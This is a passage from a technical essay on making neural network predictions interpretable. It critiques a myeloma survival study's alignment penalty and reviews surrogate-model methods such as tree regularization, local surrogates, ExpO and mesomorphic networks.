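Predicting death for everyone would get about 63 right, so all three models have learned something. But the differences between them could be due to chance. With 122 patients and an accuracy near 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/122), or about 0.04, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

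Comparing the three models patient by patient is fairer, because they all predict for the same patients. Where two yes-or-no predictions differ, one is right and the other wrong. In the case most favourable to the aligned network, it and the unpenalised network would have differed on only four patients, and the aligned one would have been right about all four. Two equally good networks that differed on four patients would split them this unevenly one time in eight. If the networks instead differed on twelve patients and the aligned one was right about eight, equally good networks would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

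The 0.721 is also biased upward because it is the best of several results on the test set. Suppose that no aligned network was really better than g and that each differed from g on ten test patients. Each network would then typically get about three more or three fewer than 85 patients right, and the best of eight unrelated networks would get 89 or 90 right on average. Networks at neighbouring strengths resemble one another, so luck would add less than that in practice, but it could easily account for 88. Choosing α on validation data would have avoided the problem.

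The network's accuracy on its development data was 0.736, higher than any of the test results. Some drop is normal, since developers tune a network to do well on the development data. But the drop means 0.721 is better read as a lucky result from a network with an underlying accuracy in the high 0.60s or low 0.70s than as a new level of performance.

None of this counts against the penalty itself. If the two networks differed on twelve patients, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 9, before allowing for the choice of the best α. A large loss of accuracy therefore looks unlikely, which may be enough for someone who wants agreement with g. Supporting the claim that alignment *improves* accuracy would require data from more patients.

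There may not have been much accuracy to gain. Chung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors and their contributions to prognosis in multiple myeloma*, measured how well different factors order patients by survival time. They used the C-statistic, which is roughly the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk dies first. Age alone scored 0.619, and adding sex and five further risk factors, mostly genomic, raised the score only to 0.724. The C-statistic is not the same as accuracy, and the study covered different patients, but a model limited to age and routine blood tests would probably not do much better than the Helsinki models.

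### An AUC that follows the accuracy

In the Helsinki results, the AUC is nearly equal to the accuracy at every penalty strength, which is odd. If the log-odds were normally distributed with the same spread among patients who died and those who survived, a model with an accuracy of 0.70 would have an AUC of about 0.77.

A likely explanation is that the software received yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the usual AUC then reduces to

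AUC = (sensitivity + specificity)/2,

where sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model predicts correctly and specificity is the share of survivals. Accuracy is also an average of those two numbers, weighted by how common each outcome is. In Helsinki the weights are 0.514 and 0.486, so the two scores almost coincide. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60, the AUC is 0.700 and the accuracy 0.703.

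Accuracy and AUC also match to four decimal places in Muschelli's own example, which has 85 positive and 84 negative cases. A yes-or-no predictor gets 50 of the positives and 52 of the negatives right, so its accuracy is 102/169, or 0.6036. Standard functions in R and Python return an AUC of 0.6036.

This is an inference from the pattern of the scores, and Rachidi and colleagues may have computed the AUC differently. If it is correct, the AUC column adds almost no information to the accuracy column, and nobody yet knows whether alignment changed how well the network orders patients by risk. The effect on ordering might be more favourable than the accuracy suggests, because accuracy doesn't reflect changes in predicted probability that don't cross the cut-off. Recomputing the AUC from the saved probabilities would take minutes.

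### Lambda light chains lose their lead

Without a penalty, free lambda light chains had the largest mean absolute Shapley value, followed by age and then LDH. At α = 1 and above, age and LDH had the two largest values. Only free lambda light chains had to drop below them, and under the Shapley formula even a weak penalty can cause that change.

By the same formula, the features that g ignores keep their order, so lambda light chains should have ranked third at every strength from 1 to 8. Instead, kappa light chains, albumin and haemoglobin each ranked third at some strengths, and lambda never returned to third place.

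Chance in training could be responsible, since Rachidi and colleagues report a single ranking for each strength. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained several models twenty times to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air. They compared the top five features from each pair of runs, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The average was 0.76 and 0.80 for two kinds of tree ensemble but 0.38 for a neural network, so two runs of the network typically shared between two and three of their top five. Each run also drew a new training set, whereas the Helsinki patients stayed the same, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of chance in Helsinki. On the other hand, the freight network had over eight times as many training cases.

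Randomness in training can change the order of features even when the data stay fixed. In an experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 50 models learned from the same training data with different random seeds, and the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable on a single test set. The Shapley calculation usually involves random sampling too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that small changes in the values can change the top three features when several have similar values. Those results concern explanations of individual cases, and averaging over 122 patients would remove some of the noise. But a stronger penalty also brings the values of the features outside g closer together. A gap of 0.05 between two of them at α = 0 shrinks to 0.006 at α = 8, while the sampling error, which comes partly from age and LDH, need not shrink with it.

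Chance easily explains why three features take turns in third place, but it explains lambda's absence less easily. If lambda, kappa, albumin and haemoglobin were equally important and the ranking at each strength were an independent draw, lambda would miss third place all eight times with probability (3/4)⁸, or about 0.10. Chance is therefore still a possible explanation, but if it is correct, lambda's lead at α = 0 was probably due to chance too.

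A second possible cause is that the lambda measurements are skewed. García de Veas Silva, Bermudo Guitarte and colleagues (2016), in *Prognostic Value of Serum Free Light Chains Measurements in Multiple Myeloma Patients*, studied 180 patients in Seville. Among the 85 whose tumours made lambda chains, the median level was 423 mg/L, but a quarter had more than 1,785 mg/L. If the Helsinki patients are similar, about 14 of the 122 test patients have levels that high, and lambda's importance may depend largely on them.

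This matters if the Shapley values are on the log-odds scale, where averaging with g compresses extreme predictions most. Suppose high lambda levels raise the predicted risk from 0.50 to 0.98 for one patient in ten and don't change it for the rest, while haemoglobin raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.65 for half the patients. If we measure each feature's contribution by the change in log-odds, the averages across all patients are 0.39 for lambda and 0.31 for haemoglobin. With g = 0.5 and α = 1, the raised risks fall to 0.74 and 0.575, and the averages fall to 0.10 and 0.15. Lambda drops below haemoglobin at once and stays there at every higher strength, as it did in Helsinki.

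The two light chains also carry overlapping information. A tumour usually makes one type, so a doctor looks at the ratio of that type to the other. In Seville this ratio predicted survival better than the level did. Of patients with a ratio below 47, 73% survived five years, against 23% of the rest. A network has to compute the ratio from both measurements, and it could plausibly divide the importance between kappa and lambda differently in each run. Finally, the training settings suited α = 0, and a stronger penalty changes their effect. Training the unpenalised network twenty times would narrow down the possibilities fastest. If lambda ranks first in only a few of those runs, there is no fall in its ranking to explain.

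Light chains may be exactly what g lacks. In the Seville data, the light-chain ratio remained a strong predictor after adjusting for other factors, while high LDH was not significantly linked to survival, although only 21 patients had it. *Revised International Staging System for Multiple Myeloma* (Palumbo, Avet-Loiseau and colleagues, 2015) pooled 4,445 patients from eleven trials and reported that 68% of those with normal LDH survived five years, against 47% of those with high LDH, which leaves little doubt that LDH matters. An aligned network at α = 8 keeps only a ninth of whatever the unpenalised network had learned from light chains. Losing the rest helps the hospital if it was noise, but if it was real, the penalty removed one of the best reasons for using a network.

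### Why most of the change comes before α = 1

In the test data, both the ordinary loss and the alignment penalty changed most between α = 0 and α = 1. The gap formula, in which the penalty divides each patient's distance from g by 1 + α, predicts how sharp the change should be. For small gaps, the divergence is roughly proportional to the squared distance, so the disagreement with g falls as 1/(1 + α)² and the extra loss from not predicting the true risk rises as (α/(1 + α))².

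| Change in α | Share of the total fall in disagreement | Share of the total rise in extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 to 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 to 8 | 5% | 29% |

The penalty changes as predicted. For the ordinary loss, the formula gives a much gentler curve if the unpenalised network has learned the true risk. But a network trained on 568 patients also has random error, and alignment divides the square of that error by (1 + α)², so this part of the loss changes as abruptly as the disagreement does. A sharp change in the test loss therefore suggests that much of the unpenalised network's departure from g was noise.

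Noise on that scale would be unsurprising. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on 4,434 people from the Framingham heart study, then trained 200 more on random resamples of the same people. The first network's predictions differed from the median of the others by 0.088 on average, so a patient told "30%" might as easily have been told "21%" or "39%". When they added a penalty that pulled the network towards the resampled ones, the average difference fell to 0.057, with no substantive change in AUC. This penalty resembles alignment, but with many networks instead of one simple model. The result suggests that some of the benefit of alignment comes from making the network's predictions more stable, regardless of the choice of g.

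The lowest strength Rachidi and colleagues tried was α = 1, so their results don't show much of this. They could have learned more from 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 than from 5, 6 and 7, because a network at α = 0.25 would keep four fifths of its differences from g and might already rank age and LDH first.

### Following the clinical stages instead

The second penalty pulls predictions towards the average outcome in each patient's clinical stage. Let nₛ be the number of patients in stage s and rₛ the share of them who died. The penalty is

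Σₛ (1/nₛ)·Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − rₛ)²,

with the inner sum over the patients in that stage. The stages are those of the R-ISS, which Palumbo and colleagues built from beta-2 microglobulin, albumin, LDH and tests for high-risk chromosome changes. Patients with good results on all four are in stage 1. Stage 3 requires a high beta-2 microglobulin level together with either high LDH or a high-risk chromosome change, and everyone else is in stage 2.

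In Helsinki the three stages held about 111, 595 and 106 patients, going by their death rates and the total number of deaths. They look rather different from the patients on whom the system was developed:

| Stage | Share of trial patients | Their five-year survival | Share of Helsinki patients | Their five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 82% | 14% | 84% |
| 2 | 62% | 62% | 73% | 45% |
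| 3 | 10% | 40% | 13% | 30% |

The lack of chromosome tests in the Helsinki records can't explain the difference. Ignoring those tests in the trial data raises stage 1 to 35% and lowers stage 3 to 5%, the opposite of the Helsinki pattern. The trial patients had a median age of 62, and people who join trials are often fitter than a hospital's usual patients, so the Helsinki group was probably older and sicker. Rachidi and colleagues were right to use local death rates instead of the published ones.

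The stage penalty reduced the network's accuracy because stage alone predicts survival poorly. More than half the patients in stages 2 and 3 died, so a network that followed the stages exactly would predict survival for stage 1 and death for the other two. It would classify 492 of the 812 patients correctly (93 + 325 + 74), an accuracy of 0.61. The regression on age and LDH scored 0.697 on the test patients, so a network that follows it loses much less accuracy.

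The penalty is also uneven, because it favours stages with fewer patients and squared error pulls less strongly near 0 and 1. Near the stage averages, a strength of 1 under this penalty has about the same effect as a strength of 2 under the first penalty in stage 1, 0.7 in stage 2 and 3 in stage 3. Stage 2, which has the most patients and the least informative average, therefore gets the weakest pull. This may be a sensible compromise, although the formula was not designed to produce it.

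The ranking changed much more than it did under the first penalty:

| Rank of feature | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| LDH | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Albumin | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Beta-2 microglobulin | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

LDH, albumin and beta-2 microglobulin rose because the stages depend on them. Age does not enter the stages, so it was bound to fall in rank, but not this far. If the penalty shrank all the features outside the stages equally, age would stay behind lambda and ahead of the rest, so it would rank no lower than fifth. The penalty's strength varies across stages, which might lower age a little further. Its fall to twelfth and recovery to ninth looks more like the result of several small values changing places from run to run.

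The stage penalty pushes age down the ranking, which is the wrong direction wherever exactly age belongs. Palumbo and colleagues found that, in the trial data, patients over 65 had a 32% higher death rate at any given time than younger patients, after adjusting for sex and stage. In Chung's data, age was informative on its own. The penalty gives a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old in stage 2 the same target of 0.546, and the stronger it is, the less the network can use age, which doctors know affects survival. A ranking headed by LDH and albumin still looks clinically plausible, even if it underrates age. A hospital could account for age and keep g easy to read by fitting it as a logistic regression on stage and age.

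### Comparisons that would settle more

Repeating the training could settle most of the open points. Several networks at each strength, trained from different random starting points, would show whether the third place moves and how much the accuracy varies by chance. More starting points would not make up for the small test set, though. Suppose an aligned and an unpenalised network give different predictions for one patient in ten, and the aligned one is truly better by the 3.3 percentage points seen here. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 730 test patients. Helsinki has only 812 patients in all, but cross-validation could use each of them for testing once, provided the search for g's features is repeated inside each training set.

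A network that receives only age and LDH is also missing. It would help show whether any advantage over the logistic regression g comes from capturing nonlinear effects, such as LDH mattering only above a certain level, or from using the other blood measurements. If the two-feature network also got about 88 patients right, the other measurements would add no visible benefit, and the hospital could print the whole model as a single chart with age on one axis and LDH on the other.

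The easiest comparison needs no new training, because Rachidi and colleagues already have the predictions of g and of the unpenalised network. According to the gap formula, an aligned network should compute a weighted average of the two. If that average does as well as the aligned network on the same patients, training with the penalty has added nothing to what the two separate models already provided.

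## Letting the simple model follow the network

A fixed auxiliary model has to exist before training starts, and the choice can depend partly on chance, as with the pair of features in the myeloma study. Several groups of researchers avoid the choice by specifying only a family of simple models, such as linear formulas or small decision trees. While the network trains, they repeatedly refit a member of the family to the network's current predictions. A simple model fitted in this way is called a surrogate. In the most direct version, the objective becomes

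mean loss of h + α·(smallest mean distance between h and any g in the family).

### One surrogate for the whole dataset

Refitting the simple model makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose that the loss and the distance are both squared errors, and that the network is flexible enough to give every combination of features its own prediction. For any particular g, the best prediction is again the weighted average (p + αg)/(1 + α). Putting it back into the objective leaves, apart from a constant that no model can change,

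α/(1 + α) · mean of (p − g)².

The best g is therefore the member of the family closest to the true risk, whatever α is. With enough data, fitting the family directly to the outcomes would give the same g. For example, suppose patients aged 60, 70 and 80 have true risks of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The best straight line through these gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. At α = 1 the network predicts the averages of the true risks and the line's values, which are 0.225, 0.55 and 0.725, and the best straight line through these averages is the same as before. With the logistic loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fitting g to the network and fitting it to the outcomes give only approximately the same result.

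A surrogate that follows the network can still matter in practice, because real networks don't reach the ideal average. In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) trained a network together with a single linear surrogate, using multi-objective optimisation to vary the balance between accuracy and agreement during training.

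Each step of the algorithm first moves the surrogate slightly closer to the network. It then computes two gradients, which describe how the prediction loss and the squared gap to the surrogate would change with each of the network's weights. The algorithm averages the two gradients in proportions a and 1 − a, choosing a to make the average as short as possible. Moving the weights a small step against this average reduces both the loss and the gap whenever some small change could reduce both.

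The shorter gradient gets more weight. If the two are at right angles and the prediction gradient is three times as long, a is 0.1 and the gap gets a weight of 0.9. The gradient of a squared gap shrinks as the gap closes, so the algorithm gives agreement more and more weight as agreement improves. This probably explains why the final gaps were so small:

| Dataset and score | Linear model alone | Network alone | Joint training | Gap to surrogate, network alone | Gap, joint training |
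|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (squared error) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| Housing (squared error) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Adult (F1) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| Magic (F1) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms. The abstract reports a loss of accuracy of less than 3 percentage points, but the F1 score on the Magic data fell by 4.

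The Magic result is also hard to interpret. A mean squared gap of 0.00003 means the surrogate's predictions are typically within 0.006 of the network's. Two models that close should give the same yes-or-no answer almost every time, so the linear surrogate should also score about 0.82. But a linear model trained directly on the outcomes scored only 0.78. Perhaps that baseline was poorly fitted, in which case a better linear model could replace the network. Or training may have left all the predictions so close to the cut-off that a tiny gap can still change the answer. The reported spread of the mean squared gap across runs, 0.001, is also much larger than the mean squared gap itself.

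In one variant, the network trained only on the outcomes while the surrogate learned to follow it. Agreement was mostly no better than with a surrogate fitted afterwards, so the network must also be trained to agree with the surrogate. In another variant, the researchers copied a finished network and trained the copy with an extra term that kept it near the original. The gap fell to 0.08 on Housing and 0.04 on Magic, and the accuracy scores matched the original network's to two decimal places on all four datasets. Charalampakos and colleagues present this variant as inferior, but someone who needs to preserve accuracy might well prefer it.

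A fixed auxiliary model requires the user to choose g and α. Joint training removes that requirement, but the user also loses control of both. No one can say beforehand which formula the network will agree with, and the algorithm determines how much accuracy is lost.

In *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a more flexible surrogate, a decision tree with gradual instead of abrupt branching, alongside a network that predicts which pieces of software contain bugs. Across 20 datasets, the tree gave the same answer as the network in 85.7% of cases, against 71.7% for LIME, a popular method that fits local surrogates after training. Their reported gains in accuracy are less trustworthy, because the results table lists the same scores for the jointly trained network on four different datasets.

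### Penalising the size of a tree

Tree regularization, developed by Wu and colleagues, penalises the size of the surrogate rather than its distance from the network. At intervals during training, a standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions. The penalty is the tree's average path length, which is the number of tests applied to a typical case before reaching an answer.

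Suppose the first question in a tree is whether a patient's LDH level exceeds 250, and the tree predicts survival if it doesn't. For the other patients, the second question is whether they are over 75. If 60% of patients stop at the first question, the average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the total number of questions in the tree because someone working by hand follows only one path at a time. A branch with many questions therefore adds little to the penalty if few patients reach it.

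Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the penalty. This doesn't work with a tree's path length, which stays constant for most small changes and then jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. This estimate varies smoothly, so training can adjust the weights to reduce it.

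The second network needs examples of weights with known path lengths, and each training step provides only one. Wu and colleagues add random weights and weights from other training runs, and they discard old examples as the main network changes. Training both networks serially took 3,977 seconds per pass through a set of speech recordings, compared with 2,116 for a network with an ordinary penalty on its weights. Updating the second network only once every 25 passes reduced the average to 2,191 seconds.

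In a small demonstration, a network had to separate points above a parabola from points below it, with some labels near the curve deliberately wrong. Strong ordinary penalties straightened the network's boundary into a line, which misclassified many points. Strong tree regularization produced a staircase-shaped boundary, because each question in a tree compares one measurement with one threshold. A staircase with a few steps follows a parabola much better than a line does.

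The real tasks involved measurements over time. One dataset covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 35 vital signs and laboratory results recorded hourly. (The paper reports 294 test patients, probably a misprint for 2,947, which would make the groups add up.) A second dataset followed 53,236 patients with HIV. The third contained recordings of 630 English speakers, in which the network had to detect consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g". The gains below are measured against networks with ordinary weight penalties and trees of about the same size.

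| Task | Gain in AUC | Path lengths where it occurred | Agreement between tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, death and treatment | 0.05–0.10 | 2–10 | 0.81–0.93 |
| HIV, low CD4 cell count | 0.03–0.15 | 10–15 | 0.84 |
| HIV, poor adherence to treatment | 0.03–0.05 | 19–25 | 0.90 |
| Speech, stop consonants | 0.05–0.10 | 20–30 | 0.85 |

The networks also beat decision trees trained directly on the outcomes. But these comparisons use the network's AUC and the path length of the tree that imitates it. A doctor who works through that tree gets the tree's answer, which differs from the network's in 7% to 19% of cases in the medical tasks. Agreement is also easier when the network gives nearly everyone the same answer, so the share of cases with the more common answer would be a useful baseline.

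A specialist in sepsis found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it relied on breathing rate and blood gases. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, since it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This pattern led to hypotheses about factors missing from the data. A two-feature g chosen beforehand could not have revealed it, and finding such patterns is the clearest advantage of letting the simple model follow the network.

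The disadvantage is that the tree may change between training runs. With strong regularization on an artificial task, seven of ten runs produced trees with identical structure, and the other three were similar. With weak regularization, the trees varied widely. The penalty is also lowest for a network that predicts the same answer for every input, because its tree needs no splits. Only the prediction loss keeps the network from doing this.

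### Separate trees for separate groups

A single small tree may not suit all patients. Intensive-care doctors, for example, already think about surgical patients differently from other patients. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, let experts divide the cases into regions and fit a separate tree in each, while keeping a single network.

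Adding up the path lengths of all the regions doesn't work well. In the paper's artificial example with two regions, training made one region trivially simple by predicting a single answer throughout it, which reduced the total even though that region's predictions were poor. The method therefore aims to penalise only the region with the longest average path. Switching abruptly from one region to another would disrupt training, so it uses a smoother rule, SparseMax, that shares the penalty among the regions closest to the maximum. With average path lengths of 5, 4.5 and 2, the rule gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the simplest region is not penalised.

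Regions let experts contribute knowledge without writing a formula. But readers must learn several trees, and each region needs its own second network to estimate path lengths. Wu and colleagues found these networks hard to keep accurate, and repeated runs often reached different solutions.

They also tried building a simple model into the prediction. A hidden Markov model assumes that a patient is always in one of a few unobserved states and moves between them with fixed probabilities. People can inspect each state, but the model's predictions may be crude. In the hybrid, a network with tree regularization corrects those predictions. A path length of zero would mean the hidden Markov model makes the predictions alone.

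For mechanical ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, while a network without the hidden Markov model needed 60. A path length of 28 is still above the 25 questions that Wu and colleagues treat as the limit for working by hand. The hybrid has an advantage over alignment with a fixed g because its simple part contributes directly to every prediction. But a person following a prediction has to understand both the hidden states and the correction.

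### A different surrogate around each case

The calculation for squared errors assumed one surrogate for the whole dataset. The conclusion changes if each patient has their own surrogate that needs to match the network only for similar patients, because a curve can be nearly straight over any short stretch without being straight overall.

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, worked out three ways to train a network towards this kind of local simplicity. All three define a neighbourhood of similar cases around each training case and fit a local surrogate to the network's predictions there. They differ in how they use the leftover disagreement:

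- The uniform criterion sets a limit on the mean disagreement in every neighbourhood and minimises the prediction loss within that limit.
- The symmetric criterion adds the mean disagreement in each neighbourhood to the loss, multiplied by a penalty strength.
- The asymmetric criterion fits the surrogate to the whole neighbourhood but penalises the network only for the disagreement at the central case.

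The asymmetric version is easier to program and faster to train. On vibration data from machine bearings, it processed 20.6 sequences per second, compared with 14.6 for the symmetric version, and gave similar results.

The neighbourhood has to contain enough cases for the penalty to constrain the network. A linear surrogate that uses only age and LDH is a flat surface, which can pass exactly through the network's predictions for almost any three patients. The penalty would then be zero, however erratic the network was. Detecting any departure from flatness takes at least four patients. With all eighteen myeloma features, a linear surrogate with a constant term has nineteen adjustable numbers, so the neighbourhood needs at least twenty patients.

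Lee and colleagues prove the general version. For d features, a linear surrogate without a constant term needs at least d + 1 cases, and a tree with up to k questions per case needs 2^k + 1. With three questions per case, a tree can have eight branches, enough to put each of eight patients on a separate one. But large neighbourhoods make the penalty harsh and the surrogate less local. In a dataset of 568 patients with eighteen measurements each, the twenty patients nearest to a given patient may not be very similar to that patient.

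### What local surrogates do to the predictions

Lee and colleagues also derive the best predictions for squared errors, linear surrogates and a network that can fit any values. They assume that all neighbourhoods are the same size and that if one case is in another's neighbourhood, the reverse is also true. Let gᵢ be the surrogate fitted around case i. Under the asymmetric criterion, every equilibrium satisfies

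h(xᵢ) = (yᵢ + α·gᵢ(xᵢ))/(1 + α).

This resembles the formula for a fixed auxiliary model, except that gᵢ depends on the network's predictions. The equation describes a state in which refitting would change neither the network nor the surrogates. Under the symmetric criterion, case i belongs to several neighbourhoods, so the average of their surrogates' predictions for that case replaces gᵢ(xᵢ).

The uniform criterion, by contrast, leaves the prediction equal to the observed outcome wherever the limit allows, and otherwise moves it only as far as the limit requires. A few difficult neighbourhoods can therefore force large changes in the prediction.

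If the true pattern is exactly linear in all the features, the local surrogates reproduce it, so the penalty leaves it intact at any strength. Aligning the network with a formula that uses only age and LDH instead shrinks the effect of light chains to 1/(1 + α) of its size, even if that effect is perfectly linear. Local surrogates penalise bends and sudden changes in the predictions rather than the use of features that the designer left out. This helps accuracy when the omitted features matter, but it does not reduce the number of features a person has to think about.

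When the surrogate is a single constant, the symmetric and asymmetric criteria amount to repeatedly averaging predictions over neighbours. Each case's prediction moves towards the average in its neighbourhood, and its neighbours' predictions have moved towards the averages in theirs. A case can therefore influence others well outside its neighbourhood, though its influence fades with each round.

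### Predicting toxicity with local trees

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on Tox21, a collection of 7,831 molecules with twelve yes-or-no measures of toxicity. The network took each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. The surrogates were decision trees that split molecules by whether they contained particular chemical structures. Neighbourhoods consisted of molecules that shared most of their structures.

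| Score | No penalty | Symmetric criterion | Uniform criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's AUC | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Surrogates' AUC | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Agreement over the whole test set | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Agreement within neighbourhoods | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |

Agreement here is the share of pairs that the surrogate ranks in the same order as the network. The symmetric criterion slightly improved the network's AUC and clearly improved agreement over the whole test set. The uniform criterion improved agreement within neighbourhoods a little more, but lowered the network's AUC by 0.07. A single tree trained on the outcomes scored only 0.617, so the local trees were useful mainly because a network guided them.

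Agreement within neighbourhoods matters most for a local explanation, and it rose only from 0.735 to 0.759. Over the whole test set, a surrogate can score well just by separating broadly toxic molecules from broadly harmless ones. But someone who asks how a small chemical change would affect toxicity needs the surrogate to order similar molecules correctly.

The evidence is also limited by neighbourhood size. About 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of at most two molecules. A tree with one split can usually fit two molecules exactly, so the penalty probably had no direct effect there. Among the rest, the median neighbourhood had 59 molecules. For that size, the surrogate tree could have five levels of splits and 32 leaves, about one for every two molecules. Shallower trees would be easier to read, and they did nearly as well. With three fewer levels, agreement over the whole test set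 was 0.958 for the penalised network and 0.914 for the unpenalised one.

### Inventing the neighbours

Tables of measurements often lack enough similar cases for a useful neighbourhood. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, solve this by inventing them. Their method, ExpO, repeats four operations for each training case:

1. Create m new points by adding random noise to the case's features.
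2. Compute the network's prediction at each new point.
3. Fit a linear formula to those predictions by least squares.
4. Add the mean squared error of that formula to the training loss, multiplied by the penalty strength.

Least squares has an exact solution that changes smoothly with the predictions, so ordinary training can adjust the network through all four operations. The invented cases don't need known outcomes. However, the computation required grows with the cube of the number of features, because the penalty has no effect unless there are at least as many invented cases as features. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

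Plumb and colleagues compared networks with and without the penalty in 20 trials on each of several datasets. They scaled the outcomes to a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give a squared error of about 1. The last two columns show how far a formula fitted by LIME was from the network's predictions near test cases.

| Dataset | Network's error, ordinary | Network's error, ExpO | Formula's error, ordinary | Formula's error, ExpO |
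|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Song release years | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

On the housing data, the formula's predictions originally differed from the network's by as much as the network's differed from the actual prices. ExpO cut the formula's error by more than half and barely changed the network's. The improvement also appeared on cases outside the training set and with a second explanation method that chooses its neighbourhoods differently. On records of 9,104 hospital patients, the penalty reduced the formula's error by at least half without affecting how accurately the network predicted death.

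The formulas can also become shorter. For one house, LIME's formula for the ordinary network had eleven nonzero coefficients after rounding, while the formula for the network trained with the version of ExpO that needs less computation had seven. The formula's error near that house fell from 1.15 to 0.02. This is one example, and the method doesn't directly penalise the number of features.

### A test with people

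To test whether better agreement helps people, Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 participants online and asked them to raise a network's predicted house price into a target range. Participants could change one feature at a time by a fixed amount. At each step, they saw a local formula's estimate of how much each change would move the predicted price.

Each participant used both an ordinary network and one trained with ExpO, side by side and starting from the same house. The researchers hid the features' names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about houses, and randomised which network appeared first. They excluded six participants who took hundreds of steps or were otherwise in the top 1% for steps in some round, probably because they were clicking at random.

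The remaining 54 participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001). When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary network and 15 had no preference. When asked which network behaved more as they expected, 26 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary network and 17 had no preference. Some people liked the ordinary network because its predicted price could jump unexpectedly into the target range.

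This is much stronger evidence than a changed ranking of features, but it supports only the claim that people could better predict what one small change would do, with a new formula available after every step. The study didn't ask them to predict prices for unfamiliar houses or find mistakes in the network. It also didn't include an ordinary linear regression, whose formula would have been exactly right at every step.

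Unlike a fixed g, ExpO doesn't provide a single formula that a person could learn once and apply to everyone. It is more accurate than a fixed g when risk depends on many features, or when their effects differ between patients. Plumb and colleagues also point out that local linear formulas describe small decision trees poorly, because a tree's predictions jump at its thresholds. Tree regularization and ExpO therefore push a network towards incompatible kinds of simplicity, and a developer has to decide which kind the users can follow.

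### A network that writes its own formula

Instead of fitting a formula to the network's predictions, one can make the network produce the formula. An interpretable mesomorphic network takes a patient's features and outputs a set of coefficients for that patient:

h(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)·x₁ + w₂(x)·x₂ + …

For yes-or-no outcomes, a final step turns the same sum into a probability. The formula reproduces the prediction exactly, but its coefficients can still be meaningless, as Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*.

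Suppose that the true rule is x₁ + 3x₂, and that a case has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4. The correct prediction is 14. Coefficients of 1 and 3 give 14, but so do 7 and 0, or 0 and 3.5. Since the network can choose new coefficients for every case, it can predict perfectly with any of these schemes. The original design also penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 4 for the true rule and 3.5 for the last alternative. The penalty thus favours a formula in which the first feature appears to have no effect. (Hammer and colleagues use 7 and 0 as their example, which the penalty would not prefer to the true rule.)

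Their remedy is a local-fidelity penalty. It creates new points between a case and a similar case with the same or nearly the same outcome. The coefficients for the original case then have to predict what the full network outputs at those points. If z is such a point, the penalty is the mean of

( h(z) − [w₀(x) + w₁(x)·z₁ + w₂(x)·z₂ + …] )².

Coefficients of 0 and 3.5 would give the wrong prediction as soon as x₁ changed, so the penalty discourages them. Unlike ExpO, this method doesn't have to fit a new regression around each case during training.

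Hammer and colleagues tested the method on artificial data generated by a known rule, 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, plus noise. For one test case, the true local effects of the two features were 0.667 and 0.905. Without the new penalty, the network gave coefficients of −0.005 and 0.009 and put nearly all of its prediction into the constant term. With the penalty, it gave 0.656 and 0.913. The mean squared errors of the two networks' predictions were 0.0115 and 0.0118, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed that one set of coefficients was useless.

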